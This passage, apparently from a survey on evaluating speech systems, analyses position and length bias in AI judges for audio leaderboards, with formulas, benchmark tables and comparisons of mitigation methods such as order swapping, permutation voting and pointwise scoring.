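Claude Sonnet 4 didn't favour padding, but it chose naturally longer answers more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose naturally longer answers about as often as people did, but strongly favoured padded ones. When Gemini judged audio in MTalk-Bench, it picked the longer answer 4.5 points less often than people did. A length-bias score measured on one kind of answer therefore can't predict how a judge will behave on another.

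Some measures find almost no length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 text judges on MT-Bench, and none had a verbosity bias above 0.010 on the paper's scale. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, and it also had the largest excess, 11.3 points, in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. The two studies give very different impressions of how serious the problem is. *Reliability without Validity* warns against applying its result to other prompts and tasks.

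Two studies allow a fairly close comparison between text and audio. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study of written answers, when annotators declared a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average, or 66.7% in English. For the four audio judges in Manakul and colleagues' study, the equivalent figures were 56% to 61%. Judges may favour length less when they hear the answers, but the two studies used different judges and different answers. The written pairs differed in length by an average of 91 words, while the spoken pairs had to differ by only five tokens.

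### Testing the same thing in speech

These results are all about written answers, and the lawyers were human. The results show that length and quality can be partly separated, but they don't give the size of the effect for an audio judge. The closest work on speech is by Huo and colleagues, who study length as one of several acoustic shortcuts in speech judges. Neither Manakul and colleagues nor Du and colleagues padded or shortened the answers in their tests.

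A speech version of the padding test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could write a short answer and a padded one, have the same synthetic voice read both at the same speed, and play each pair to the judge in both orders. If the judge chose the padded answer, they could add a third recording with the short answer's words and longer pauses. The judge would be responding to duration if it also preferred this recording to the short one, and to the extra words if it preferred only the padded answer.

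People would need to hear the same recordings, because a padded answer that seems harmless in a transcript may be irritating to listen to. MTalk-Bench doesn't let listeners leave a page early, which gives them time to hear both answers in full but hides when a real user would have stopped listening. Researchers could measure directly when an answer becomes too long by recording when people choose to stop.

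## How do the two biases distort a leaderboard?

Position bias changes the order of a leaderboard only when some systems occupy the favoured slot more often than others, and developers can prevent this by putting each system in each slot equally often. Length bias is harder to avoid, because a system that gives long answers does so in every comparison. Some audio judges still produce rankings that agree closely with human ones, so a biased judge can still order a leaderboard well, although the win rates are less reliable than the order.

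### A simple model of slot bias

Suppose a judge picks the first slot in 20% of comparisons, whatever the answers are. In the other 80%, it compares the answers and picks system X over the baseline 60% of the time. X then wins 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68% of comparisons if it is always first, but only 0.8 × 60% = 48% if it is always second, which makes it seem slightly worse than the baseline instead of clearly better.

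More generally:

win rate = (1 − r) × q + r × a

Here r is the share of comparisons that the first slot wins automatically, q is how often the judge prefers the system in the rest, and a is the share of comparisons in which the system is in the first slot. These are the results for three systems when r is 20%:

| System | Preferred when the judge compares the answers (q) | Always first | First half the time | Always second |
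|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 68% | 58% | 48% |
| Y | 55% | 64% | 54% | 44% |
| Z | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

If a leaderboard always puts the baseline first, every system gets the win rate in the last column. All three score 10 points lower than they would with balanced slots, so their order stays the same. But any system with a q below 62.5% seems to lose to the baseline, including X, which the judge actually prefers.

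The ranking can change when systems don't have the same share of first slots. If Y is always first and X always second, Y's win rate is 64% and X's is 48%. But Y already overtakes X once its share of first slots is more than 20 percentage points above X's, for example 61% against 39%. The same problem arises when developers publish their own win rates against a shared baseline but use different slot rules.

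Balancing the slots doesn't restore the original preferences either. X's lead over the baseline shrinks from 10 points to 8, because the 20% of verdicts that depend on the slot carry no information about the answers.

The model assumes that r is the same for every system. In practice, the slot probably decides close comparisons more often, so a fixed slot would move systems near the baseline more than systems that win or lose almost every time. *M5-TTS* (2026), a report on a small speech synthesiser, contains an example with a clear winner. An in-house reward model judged the same 311 pairs in both orders, and the win rate was 84.89% in one order and 86.50% in the other, a difference of five wins. In total, 23 verdicts changed. If there were no ties, 14 changes favoured one system and 9 the other, so most cancelled out.

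### Length stays with the system

The same formula works for length if a is the share of comparisons in which the system gives the longer answer. A system that always gives the longer answer would win 68%, and an equally good but brief one would win 48%. Changing the slots doesn't affect these figures, and more comparisons would make them more precise without removing the bias.

The effect of length bias on the ranking depends partly on the baseline. If two systems always give longer answers than the baseline, and the bias depends only on which answer is longer, they gain equally and their order doesn't change. If one system's answers are usually longer than the baseline's and the other's are usually shorter, the first gains and the second loses. In an arena, where systems are compared directly with each other, the system that gives the longest answers has an advantage over every opponent.

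Huo and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2026 with 149 pairs of sentences that had the same meaning but differed in detail. A synthesiser read both sentences in a pair in the same voice. Five judges gave the more detailed sentence an average win rate of 71%, counting ties as half a win. Human listeners gave it 54.7% on a sample of 18 pairs, which isn't clearly above chance.

Longer duration alone didn't make judges favor a recording. When Huo and colleagues padded the concise recording with silence, the judges preferred the padded version only 41% of the time. When the speech was repeated instead, they preferred the longer version 46% of the time. A system is therefore more likely to gain from richer wording than from speaking slowly or pausing. However, the judges were rating the naturalness or quality of the speech, so their preference might be different when rating how useful an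 answer is.

### The biases in Elo points

A preference rate p corresponds to this Elo gap:

Elo gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

These are the conversions for the slot and length preferences in MTalk-Bench, the listening arena of Du and colleagues:

| Evaluator | Advantage of the favoured slot | Advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 points (first) | 14 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 10 points (first) | 50 points |
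| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 10 points (second) | 60 points |
| Human listeners | 6 points (second) | 45 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first answer 52.4% of the time, the rate expected if that answer came from a system rated 16 points higher. Qwen-Omni-Turbo picked the longer answer 58.6% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 60 points.

The four systems that human voters rated highest were Step-Audio-Chat (1049), Doubao (1037), Qwen-Omni-Turbo (1034) and GPT-4o Realtime (1030). At these ratings, Step-Audio-Chat should beat GPT-4o Realtime only 52.7% of the time. The slot advantage is nearly as large as this 19-point spread, and the length advantage is three times the spread.

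The biases would not necessarily reorder the four systems. The advantage of being first cancels out if every system is first in half of its comparisons. If one system were first in 60% of them, it would gain about 3 points, enough to close the gap between Doubao and Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

The length figure includes real differences in quality, because longer answers are sometimes better. Compared with the listeners' figure of 45 points, Qwen-Omni-Turbo's is 15 points higher, GPT-4o Realtime's is 5 points higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 31 points lower. These differences are rough because the listeners and the judges heard different pairs.

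The published ratings also likely understate the real gaps, because with K set to only 4, ratings move slowly from their starting value of 1000. Du and colleagues rated meaning, tone and background sound separately, with about 100 human comparisons per system for each. After that many comparisons, a rating has covered a little less than half the distance to its final value, so the 19-point spread might grow to about 40 with many more votes. The biases would shrink in the same way, so a 60-point length advantage would appear in the published ratings as roughly 26 points, and a 16-point slot advantage as about 7.

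Chance is at least as big a problem for these four systems. With so few votes, the gap between two equally good systems would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Du and colleagues also found that when ratings differed only slightly, the differences in win rate were often unstable or even went in the opposite direction.

Leaderboards with more votes can also be close. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports the October 9, 2026 standings of the Artificial Analysis Speech Arena, where people vote on anonymous recordings of the same script. The top six systems scored between 1142 and 1201, with 95% intervals of ±14 to ±17. An audio judge with a 16-point slot advantage could easily reorder some of them if the slots were unbalanced. Wordiness would matter much less because every system reads the same words.

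### Why a ranking can survive

The best evidence against serious distortion comes from the spoken version of Chatbot Arena. Manakul and colleagues used GPT-4o-Audio to rank the systems in this data and compared its ranking with the original human one. On a sample of 1,000 items, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.902, or 0.931 when they joined the clips and added four worked examples.

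In a separate analysis of all 7,800 items, four judges did even better. The table sets these correlations beside the lock rates and length preferences from the earlier tests. It gives two lock rates for GPT-4o-Audio because the published figures conflict:

| Judge | Lock rate | Longer minus shorter, on pairs that people rated equal | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.4% | +16.6 points | 0.970 |
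| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | +19.8 points | 0.956 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | +10.1 points | 0.973 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 10.2% or 13.2% | +11.4 points | 0.973 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash had the most position bias and gave the right verdict on only 52.1% of items, but its ranking was almost as close to the human ranking as those of the best two judges. Errors in individual verdicts can cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The number of comparisons seems to have mattered more than the biases, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human ranking was only 0.805 on the smaller sample.

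Manakul and colleagues give two reasons why length bias distorted the leaderboard so little. First, it mainly affects answers of similar quality, and people rated only about 20% of the pairs equal. Second, they say it doesn't favour particular systems.

If the first reason is right, the possible damage is small unless the systems are very close. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judges equal pairs, a system whose responses are always longer wins 59.9% of the time instead of 50%. Since only a fifth of pairs are equal, its overall win rate would rise by about 2 percentage points, or 14 Elo points for a system that would otherwise win half its comparisons. With GPT-4o-Audio as the judge, the gain would be about 1.1 percentage points, or 8 Elo points.

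However, the length test left out the other 80% of pairs. Manakul and colleagues also don't report each system's average answer length, which would help check the second reason. That reason may hold for these chatbots but fail for a leaderboard where one system gives unusually long answers.

A high correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking means that a judge predicts human votes well, but it doesn't rule out length bias. If the voters also preferred longer answers, a judge with the same preference would match their ranking better because of it, and the judge and the voters could both overrate the same systems.

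The MTalk-Bench ratings are a reason not to assume that every audio judge's ranking will reach a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking. When its ten voice systems are ranked by their overall arena ratings, the correlation is 0.77 with Qwen-Omni-Turbo as the judge, 0.67 with GPT-4o Realtime and 0.47 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen-Omni-Turbo also had the strongest preference for long answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the weakest. With ten systems and noisy ratings, this pattern could easily be chance, but it fits the possibility that judges agree better with listeners when they share their preference for length.

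### SpeakBench's thirteen systems

SpeakBench is a harder test than the spoken Chatbot Arena because the judge has to consider delivery as well as content. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the highest correlation, 0.91, with three prompts. With a single prompt, it reached 0.846 and GPT-4o-Audio reached 0.731. Adding worked examples to the three-prompt version lowered Gemini's correlation to 0.857. With only 13 systems, the 95% interval around 0.91 is roughly 0.7 to 0.97, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

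The largest disagreement concerns a pipeline that transcribes the user's speech, has Llama 3 write an answer and reads it aloud with a synthesiser. It came third by the judge's ranking and seventh by the human one. It might seem natural to blame length bias, since a text model can write long answers, but the win rates suggest a simpler explanation:

| System | Human win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
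| GPT-4o-Audio + ASR + TTS | 67.31% | 41.05% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash text + TTS | 59.48% | 42.59% |
| GPT-4o text + TTS | 57.69% | 41.98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash + ASR + TTS | 56.63% | 37.65% |
| ASR + Llama 3 + TTS | 56.35% | 42.90% |

People compared random pairs of systems, while the judge compared every system with GPT-4o-Audio, so the two columns aren't on the same scale and gaps are meaningful only within a column. The Llama 3 pipeline is less than 2 points ahead of sixth place in the judge's column and about 3 points behind fourth place in the human column. With 508 human judgements, or about 78 per system, each human win rate has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The pipeline could therefore move several places in either ranking by chance.

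Position bias is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the judge probably heard each pair in both orders. All 13 of its win rates are consistent with 162 judgements per system, with ties counted as half a win, and judging 81 instructions in both orders would give that total. On this count, the pipeline scored 69.5 out of 162 and the sixth-place system scored 66.5.

Length bias remains possible. With the length of each system's answers, researchers could check whether the pipeline won more often when its answer was longer than the baseline's. Longer answers might also win because their content is better, so people would have to judge the same pairs.

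The overall correlation of 0.91 comes mostly from large differences between systems. Human win rates run from 11.9% for Moshi to 80.25% for GPT-4o-Audio, and a bias of a few points can't reverse a gap of that size. The systems in fourth to eighth place are within 5 points of each other, so the correlation is very little help to a developer choosing between two of them.

### How current leaderboards assign slots

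Speech leaderboards generally avoid the worst case in the slot model. In EmergentTTS-Eval, Manku and colleagues randomly assign the candidate and the baseline to the two slots for each text. Liu and colleagues used the same method in SpeechParaling-Bench (2026), with Doubao as the baseline in Chinese and Gemini Audio in English.

Randomly choosing which response comes first works well when there are many comparisons. Over EmergentTTS-Eval's 1,645 texts, a system will usually be first between 47.6% and 52.4% of the time. If position decided 20% of verdicts, an imbalance at the edge of this range would change the win rate by half a percentage point. With only 82 instructions, as in SpeakBench, the change would be about 2 points.

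Other developers present every pair in both orders, so each system appears equally often in each position. *TontaubeV1* (2026), a report on a speech synthesiser, does this with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Its 400 book passages, each judged in both orders, give 800 judgements for each competing system.

None of this makes win rates comparable between judges. Manku and colleagues had several models judge the same recordings against the same baseline:

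| System | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame1B | 16.0% | 25.3% | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| Orpheus TTS | 30.1% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 48.6% |
| Hume AI | 42.7% | 48.0% | 47.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-Audio (Ballad voice) | 65.2% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |

As a judge, Qwen2.5-Omni gives every system a win rate close to 50%. The slot model predicts this when responses are assigned to slots at random and the slot decides most verdicts. Random guessing would have the same effect, so the table doesn't prove position bias. On the eight systems that people also compared, Qwen2.5-Omni's ranking still had a correlation of 0.881 with the human ranking, against 0.905 for the other three judges in the table. A judge can therefore get the order nearly right while making the differences between systems look far too small.

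*REAL* (2026) found a milder version of this distortion with its own judge of how lifelike speech sounds. The judge ranked four systems in the same order as people did, but it underestimated Qwen3-TTS's win rate by 14.6 points and overestimated OmniVoice's by 13.4, moving both towards the middle.

In *TontaubeV1* the error may go the other way. Its system had a win rate of 82.1% against Fish Audio S2 Pro when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged, and 70.25% when human listeners did. Gemini heard both orders and both systems read the same text, so playback order and wordiness can't easily explain the difference. The listeners heard different recordings of the *TontaubeV1* system than Gemini did, and they couldn't declare a tie. Their choices may also vary more than a single judge's, which would bring their win rate closer to 50%.

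### How they treat length

Leaderboards for speech synthesisers mostly avoid length bias through their design. In EmergentTTS-Eval, both systems read the same text, so neither can gain by adding information. The recordings can still differ in duration if the systems speak at different paces, pause differently, or skip or add words. The protection also requires both systems to get the same version of the text. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* used rewritten texts, so the wording would match only if the baseline read them too.

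Leaderboards for voice assistants are less protected from length bias, because each system writes its own answer. SpeakBench tells the judge not to let length influence it, but its published win rates aren't adjusted for length. MTalk-Bench measures the preference for longer answers but doesn't remove it from the ratings.

SpeechParaling-Bench combines the two designs. In two of its three tasks, systems repeat a given sentence with a certain emotion, pace or other feature, so the wording is fixed. In the third, situational adaptation, they respond freely to a user. In Chinese, Qwen3-Omni-Realtime scored 4.7% and 5.8% against Doubao on the two fixed-wording tasks and 49.3% on the free responses.

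This may simply mean that Qwen3-Omni-Realtime is better at conversation than at following instructions about its voice. But the free responses are also the only part of the benchmark where longer answers could raise a system's score, so publishing answer lengths alongside the scores would be most useful there.

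## Does changing the order, or scoring each answer alone, remove position bias?

Presenting each pair in both orders removes a judge's overall preference for one position, but it can't recover the verdicts that depended on position. Each system gets half of those verdicts, so the systems look more alike than they are. Scoring each answer alone avoids position bias, but in a direct test on speech quality it was much less accurate than comparing pairs. It seems to work better when the judge answers several yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall score.

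### Telling the judge to ignore order

The cheapest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, because this needs no extra calls to the judge. Manakul and colleagues tried this with spoken conversations, telling four judges to "avoid any position biases" and not to let length influence the evaluation. Each judge still chose the same position in both orders for at least 10% of pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 23.4%. All four also still favoured the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. The SpeakBench prompt contained a similar instruction, and GPT-4o-Audio chose the same position in both orders for 22.3% of those pairs.

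The instruction about order may have reduced the biases somewhat, but Manakul and colleagues didn't run the same pairs without it. Their prompts for speaking rate and speech quality didn't mention order, and GPT-4o-Audio's lock rates on those tasks were higher, at 30.5% to 50.3%. But those tasks also differed in difficulty and didn't allow ties. To measure the instruction's effect, researchers would need to run the same pairs with and without it.

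### One order or both

In the slot model from the previous section, the first slot automatically wins 20% of comparisons, and the judge prefers system X to the baseline in 60% of the rest. Without position bias, X's win rate would be 60%. These are the results under different rules:

| Rule | Judge calls per pair | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 1 | 68% |
| X always second | 1 | 48% |
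| One random order per pair | 1 | 58% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 58% |
| Both orders, disagreement counted as a tie | 2 | 58% if a tie is half a win |
| Both orders, disagreement dropped | 2 | 60% |

Randomising the order of the answers requires no extra judging, and Liu and colleagues do it in SpeechParaling-Bench. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how often a judge picks an answer because of its position. In one test with randomised order in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 52.4% of 378 pairs, which could mean that it guessed or that it mostly picked one position. The researchers also reported how often each judge picked each position. Those rates can reveal a strong preference for one position, but not bias that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in about as many others.

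Presenting every pair in both orders measures the lock rate directly but doubles the number of calls. SpeakBench compares 12 systems with a baseline on 82 instructions, so this takes 1,968 calls instead of 984.

For a fixed number of calls, judging more pairs once in random order can give a more precise win rate than judging fewer pairs in both orders. Suppose that X and the baseline are nearly equal, the lock rate is 20%, and a developer can make 1,000 calls. Judging 500 pairs in both orders gives X's win rate a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. Judging 1,000 different pairs in random order gives about 1.6, because judging an unlocked pair in the second order only repeats the first verdict. In this model, judging in both orders is more precise only when the lock rate is above 50%.

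A developer with plenty of pairs could therefore randomise the order in most of them and judge a few hundred in both orders to measure the lock rate. A small, fixed benchmark like SpeakBench has no new pairs to use the saved calls on, so it makes more sense to judge every pair in both orders.

### Why differences between systems shrink

When a judge locks on a pair, X gets one win and one loss, or half a win on average. X's win rate over both orders is therefore 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60% = 58%. More generally:

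averaged win rate − 50% = (1 − l) × (q − 50%)

Here l is the lock rate and q is X's win rate on the unlocked pairs. X would get 55% with a lock rate of 50%, and every system would get 50% with a lock rate of 100%.

In the July 2026 tests with concatenated input, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking locked on every pair in all four tasks. Averaging its verdicts would produce a perfectly balanced leaderboard that contained no information, but readers could easily conclude that the systems were equally good. Developers should therefore publish the lock rate beside the win rates.

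Dividing X's 8-point lead over 50% by 1 − l, or dropping the locked pairs, undoes the shrinkage and brings X back to 60%. Both methods assume that X deserves to win 60% of the locked pairs too. If the judge locks mostly on pairs whose answers are almost equally good, 60% overstates X's lead.

The size of the shrinkage also depends on how the bias works. In the slot model, the judge ignores the answers in a fifth of comparisons, however much they differ. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, treat position as a bonus that a large enough difference in quality can overcome. If x is an answer's lead in quality, the probability that the judge prefers it is:

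σ(γx + β) when it comes first

σ(γx − β) when it comes second

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is the bonus for the first slot. When two answers are equally good, the judge's bias towards the first slot is D = σ(β) − σ(−β).

Averaging the two orders makes the judge less sensitive to small differences. The slope of σ at β is σ(β) × σ(−β), which equals (1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2, or (1 − D²)/4, compared with 1/4 without a bonus. The averaged verdicts therefore respond to a small difference in quality as if the judge's sensitivity were γ × (1 − D²).

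If D is 0.2, as in the slot model above, 96% of the sensitivity remains. The slot model keeps only 80% of each system's lead, even though both judges have the same lean between equal answers. The lean alone therefore doesn't determine how much averaging shrinks the results.

Strong leans reduce sensitivity much more. The tests with identical clips give a rough estimate of D, because those clips are equally good by construction. The formula then gives a remaining sensitivity of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, 56% for Voxtral Small, 42% for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct and 36% for GPT-Audio. It gives zero for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which always picked the first copy. These estimates apply only to small differences on a similar task. Audio Flamingo 3 still picked the angry clip over the neutral one in 95% of presentations.

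*OSCAR* tested the formula on text judges. It estimated each judge's position effect on 594 prompts and measured the judge's sensitivity on another 198, with and without that effect. For the 15 judges that allowed the comparison, the loss of sensitivity closely matched the formula's prediction (the logarithms of the two ratios had a correlation of 0.99). In a separate comparison, averaging both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity.

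Their remedy is to add a position term, β, to the statistical model that turns verdicts into scores. This needs no extra judge calls if the answer order varies and is recorded. On four text datasets, it reduced prediction error (log loss) on new comparisons by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, adding the term moved first place from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first.

A position term can't correct a judge whose choices don't depend on the answers. One text judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its sensitivity was still zero in the held-out test after the adjustment. *OSCAR* uses one position term per judge within a dataset. For audio, a separate term for each task would be safer, because GPT-4o-Audio favoured the first clip when judging speech quality and the second when judging speaking rate.

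### Counting disagreement as a tie

When the judge picks the same position in both orders, calling the pair a tie gives the same win rate as averaging the two verdicts, as long as a tie counts as half a win. The two methods differ when the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. Averaging gives the winner three quarters of a win, while a rule that requires the same winner in both orders calls the pair a tie.

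The difference matters more for accuracy. *Judging the Judges* tested the tie rule on five text judges, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other has features that make it superficially attractive. These are the rates of agreement with the reference labels:

| Text judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
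|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench, where some human labels are ties, and hurt on LLMBar. *Judging the Judges* concludes that the swap discards correct verdicts and recommends against it on data like LLMBar.

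That conclusion depends on the scoring rule. On a locked pair, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single random order would be right half the time by chance. Calling the pair a tie is scored as wrong every time, so the expected loss in accuracy is half the lock rate. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would fit a lock rate of about 22%. If a tie earned half a point instead, the expected loss would disappear. The judge can still tell the answers apart as well as before, so the fall in accuracy is mainly a reason not to use this rule when every pair needs a winner.

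*ParaPairAudioBench* reports the share of pairs on which an audio judge is both consistent and correct. This measure excludes verdicts that are correct only by luck, so it is useful alongside ordinary accuracy.

A better prompt can also reduce disagreements. *Judging the Judges* combined the order swap with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 71.0%. Claude's share of ties was 32.8% with the swap alone and 12.5% with the combined method. On LLMBar, though, the combined method reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy to 53.5%, while reasoning in a single order raised it to 70.5%.

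These gains may not carry over to audio judges. Reasoning can help a text judge examine answers it can read, but it can't recover sounds an audio judge failed to detect. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking produced long reasoning and still locked on every pair.

### Voting over more orders

With more than two options, a judge can see several orders and take a majority vote. Lin and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with four options. Cyclic permutation rotates the options so that each appears once in each position, which takes four calls per question. Full permutation uses all 24 orders, which takes 22,392 calls per model on the 933 questions they used from MMAU, a test of audio understanding.

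Both methods raised accuracy in every test across six models and four datasets, two with written questions and two with spoken ones. The largest gain was Voxtral Mini's on MMAU, from 55.0% to 63.4% with full permutation. Most of the benefit often came from the first four orders, and in two cases cyclic permutation was slightly more accurate than full permutation.

The bias measures improved less consistently. One of them, the relative standard deviation (RSD), compares accuracy on questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D. It is the standard deviation of the four accuracies divided by their mean, so a model with equal accuracy on all four would score zero. With full permutation, RSD fell in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and rose in the other five. These are three of the five:

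| Model and dataset | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, full permutation | RSD, original order | RSD, full permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, spoken MMAR | 63.1% | 65.5% | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| Voxtral Mini, spoken MMAU | 54.2% | 59.8% | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| Voxtral Small, spoken MMAU | 62.3% | 66.5% | 0.074 | 0.107 |

A higher RSD after full permutation probably reflects a difference in difficulty between the questions whose answer was originally A and those whose answer was B, C or D, rather than an increase in position bias. The 24 orders are the same whichever order a question started in, so the starting position of the correct answer can't affect the vote, apart from random variation and the handling of draws. Lin and colleagues warn that RSD can be misleading when the correct answers are unevenly distributed, and in MMAU 38.3% of them are A and only 12.6% are D.

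This reasoning doesn't apply to cyclic permutation, which uses only four orders. Each option appears in every position, but the same options stay next to each other, so the starting order can still affect the result.

Pairwise judging may not see similar gains, because two answers have only two orders. Voting over both orders is the same as an order swap, and the vote is tied whenever the judge picks the same position both times. Adding more votes requires running the judge repeatedly in each order, which reduces random variation but adds no new positions.

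*Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* averaged ten judge outputs per pair of clips, five in each order. This cancelled SpeechJudge-GRM's strong bias towards the second clip, but the judge agreed with human labels on only 42% to 56% of pairs in the four main test sets. Live-ProsodyJudge, the paper's new judge, reached 70% to 84% with the same procedure.

For Live-ProsodyJudge, agreement rose by 2 to 9 percentage points on the main sets when ten order-balanced outputs replaced a single output. The experiment changed both the number of outputs and the order, so some of the gain probably came from repetition alone.

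### Training a judge on both orders

Training could reduce position bias without requiring every later comparison to be run twice. For Live-ProsodyJudge's training data, Gemini judged each pair four times, twice in each order, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which it chose the same clip all four times. They also balanced the winning clips between the two slots, so the model couldn't improve its predictions by learning to pick one slot more often.

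They also tried a looser filter that accepted three-to-one votes. The strict version agreed with people more often on three of the four main test sets, and the largest difference was 80.0% against 73.0%. Stricter filtering seems to improve accuracy, but the researchers didn't report position bias for the looser version.

The filter removes the pairs on which Gemini was least certain, leaving fewer difficult examples for the new judge. It also keeps any error Gemini makes in both orders, such as a consistent preference for a particular type of voice.

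In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained another audio judge by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 321,000 examples with written explanations. They tested it in both orders, and its verdicts were consistent for 84.95% of comparisons of content and 96.10% of comparisons of vocal features such as emotion and gender. They argue that this consistency makes the judge more efficient, because judging both orders requires running the judge twice.

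About 15% of SageLM's verdicts on content still changed when the answers were swapped, so it's still necessary to run both orders when systems are close. SageLM was also more accurate on vocal features (83% to 99%) than on content (67% to 73%), so its better consistency on vocal features may reflect an easier task. Ge and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the order in training, and they don't report the original model's consistency, so their results can't show whether training reduced position bias.

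### Scoring each answer alone

Manakul and colleagues tested pointwise scoring on speech quality by having GPT-4o-Audio rate single clips from 1 to 5. They then compared the scores of the two clips in each pair. If the clip with the better human rating scored higher, the judge was right, and equal scores counted as half right:

| Method | Synthetic English (SOMOS) | Noisy Mandarin (TMHINTQ) | Synthetic Thai (ThaiMOS) |
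|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, no examples | 52.8% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Pointwise, four examples as separate files | 50.3% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Pointwise, four concatenated examples | 55.3% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Pairwise, no examples | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.5% |

Pointwise scoring avoids position bias, but without examples it was close to guessing. Pairwise comparison was much more accurate and so the better choice here, even though the judge picked the same position in both orders on 30.5% to 38.5% of these pairs. If its 70.5% accuracy on SOMOS holds across both orders, it was right on about 83% of the pairs where it picked the same answer both times.

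The scores were also far from the human ones. Without examples, the mean squared error was 3.2 to 3.4, or a typical error of about 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The pairwise results derived from these scores show that the judge often ranked clips in the wrong order, so the errors weren't just a constant offset that would leave the ranking unchanged.

Equal scores may explain part of the failure. A judge that gives every clip a 4 would have 50% accuracy, because the half-point rule counts each tie as half correct. Manakul and colleagues don't report how often the scores were equal, so it isn't clear whether the judge couldn't detect the differences or the scale was too coarse to record them.

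Du and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the yes-or-no criteria in MTalk-Bench, finding that judges agreed with people more often when using these criteria than when comparing responses in pairs. Some criteria applied to every response, some to one area such as emotion, and some only to a particular dialogue. A language model wrote the dialogue-specific criteria, and trained annotators revised them.

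The published scores allow a check on the rankings. These are the Spearman correlations between each judge's overall ranking of the ten voice systems and the human ranking made by the same method:

| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Yes-or-no criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.78 |

All three correlations are higher with the criteria, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro's is much higher. Even that increase is uncertain because there are only ten systems. Two weak systems, Moshi and AnyGPT, came last or second to last in every ranking made with the criteria, which raises all three correlations in that column.

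The two studies don't really conflict, because they gave the judges different tasks. Manakul and colleagues asked for one overall score for how a short clip sounded, and counted each pair as right or wrong. Du and colleagues asked specific questions about full answers, often about their content, and averaged the results over 270 dialogues. Judging whether an answer is relevant takes less calibration than choosing between a 3 and a 4. Averaging also cancels out many individual mistakes.

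Yes-or-no criteria can still miss differences between good systems. Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored the top six systems between 81.7 and 84.0, so a few changed answers could reorder them. When systems score this closely, a developer could use the criteria to find specific faults and compare their responses in both orders to choose between them, although the sources don't test this combination.

### When the judge copies a label

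Describing the sound in text can also help a judge score a single answer. Du and colleagues found that judges' ratings of non-verbal cues, such as laughter, had close to zero correlation with people's ratings when the judges received raw audio. The correlation was often above 0.85 when they received transcripts with notes on those cues. However, the notes had to be correct, and a judge that relies on them may not detect errors.

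*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* tested judges on clips of acted speech, with eight emotions to choose from. The judges received a text description of each clip, with a transcript, information about the speaker and phrases such as "mean pitch is high". From this description alone, they named the right emotion 13% to 19% of the time, a little above the 12.5% expected from guessing. When the description also included the correct label from an emotion classifier, five of the six judges reached 80%, and almost all of the improvement came from the label.

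The researchers then put a wrong label in the description and supplied the audio as well, so the judges had a chance to notice the error:

| Judge | Right emotion, audio alone | Right emotion, audio and a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% |
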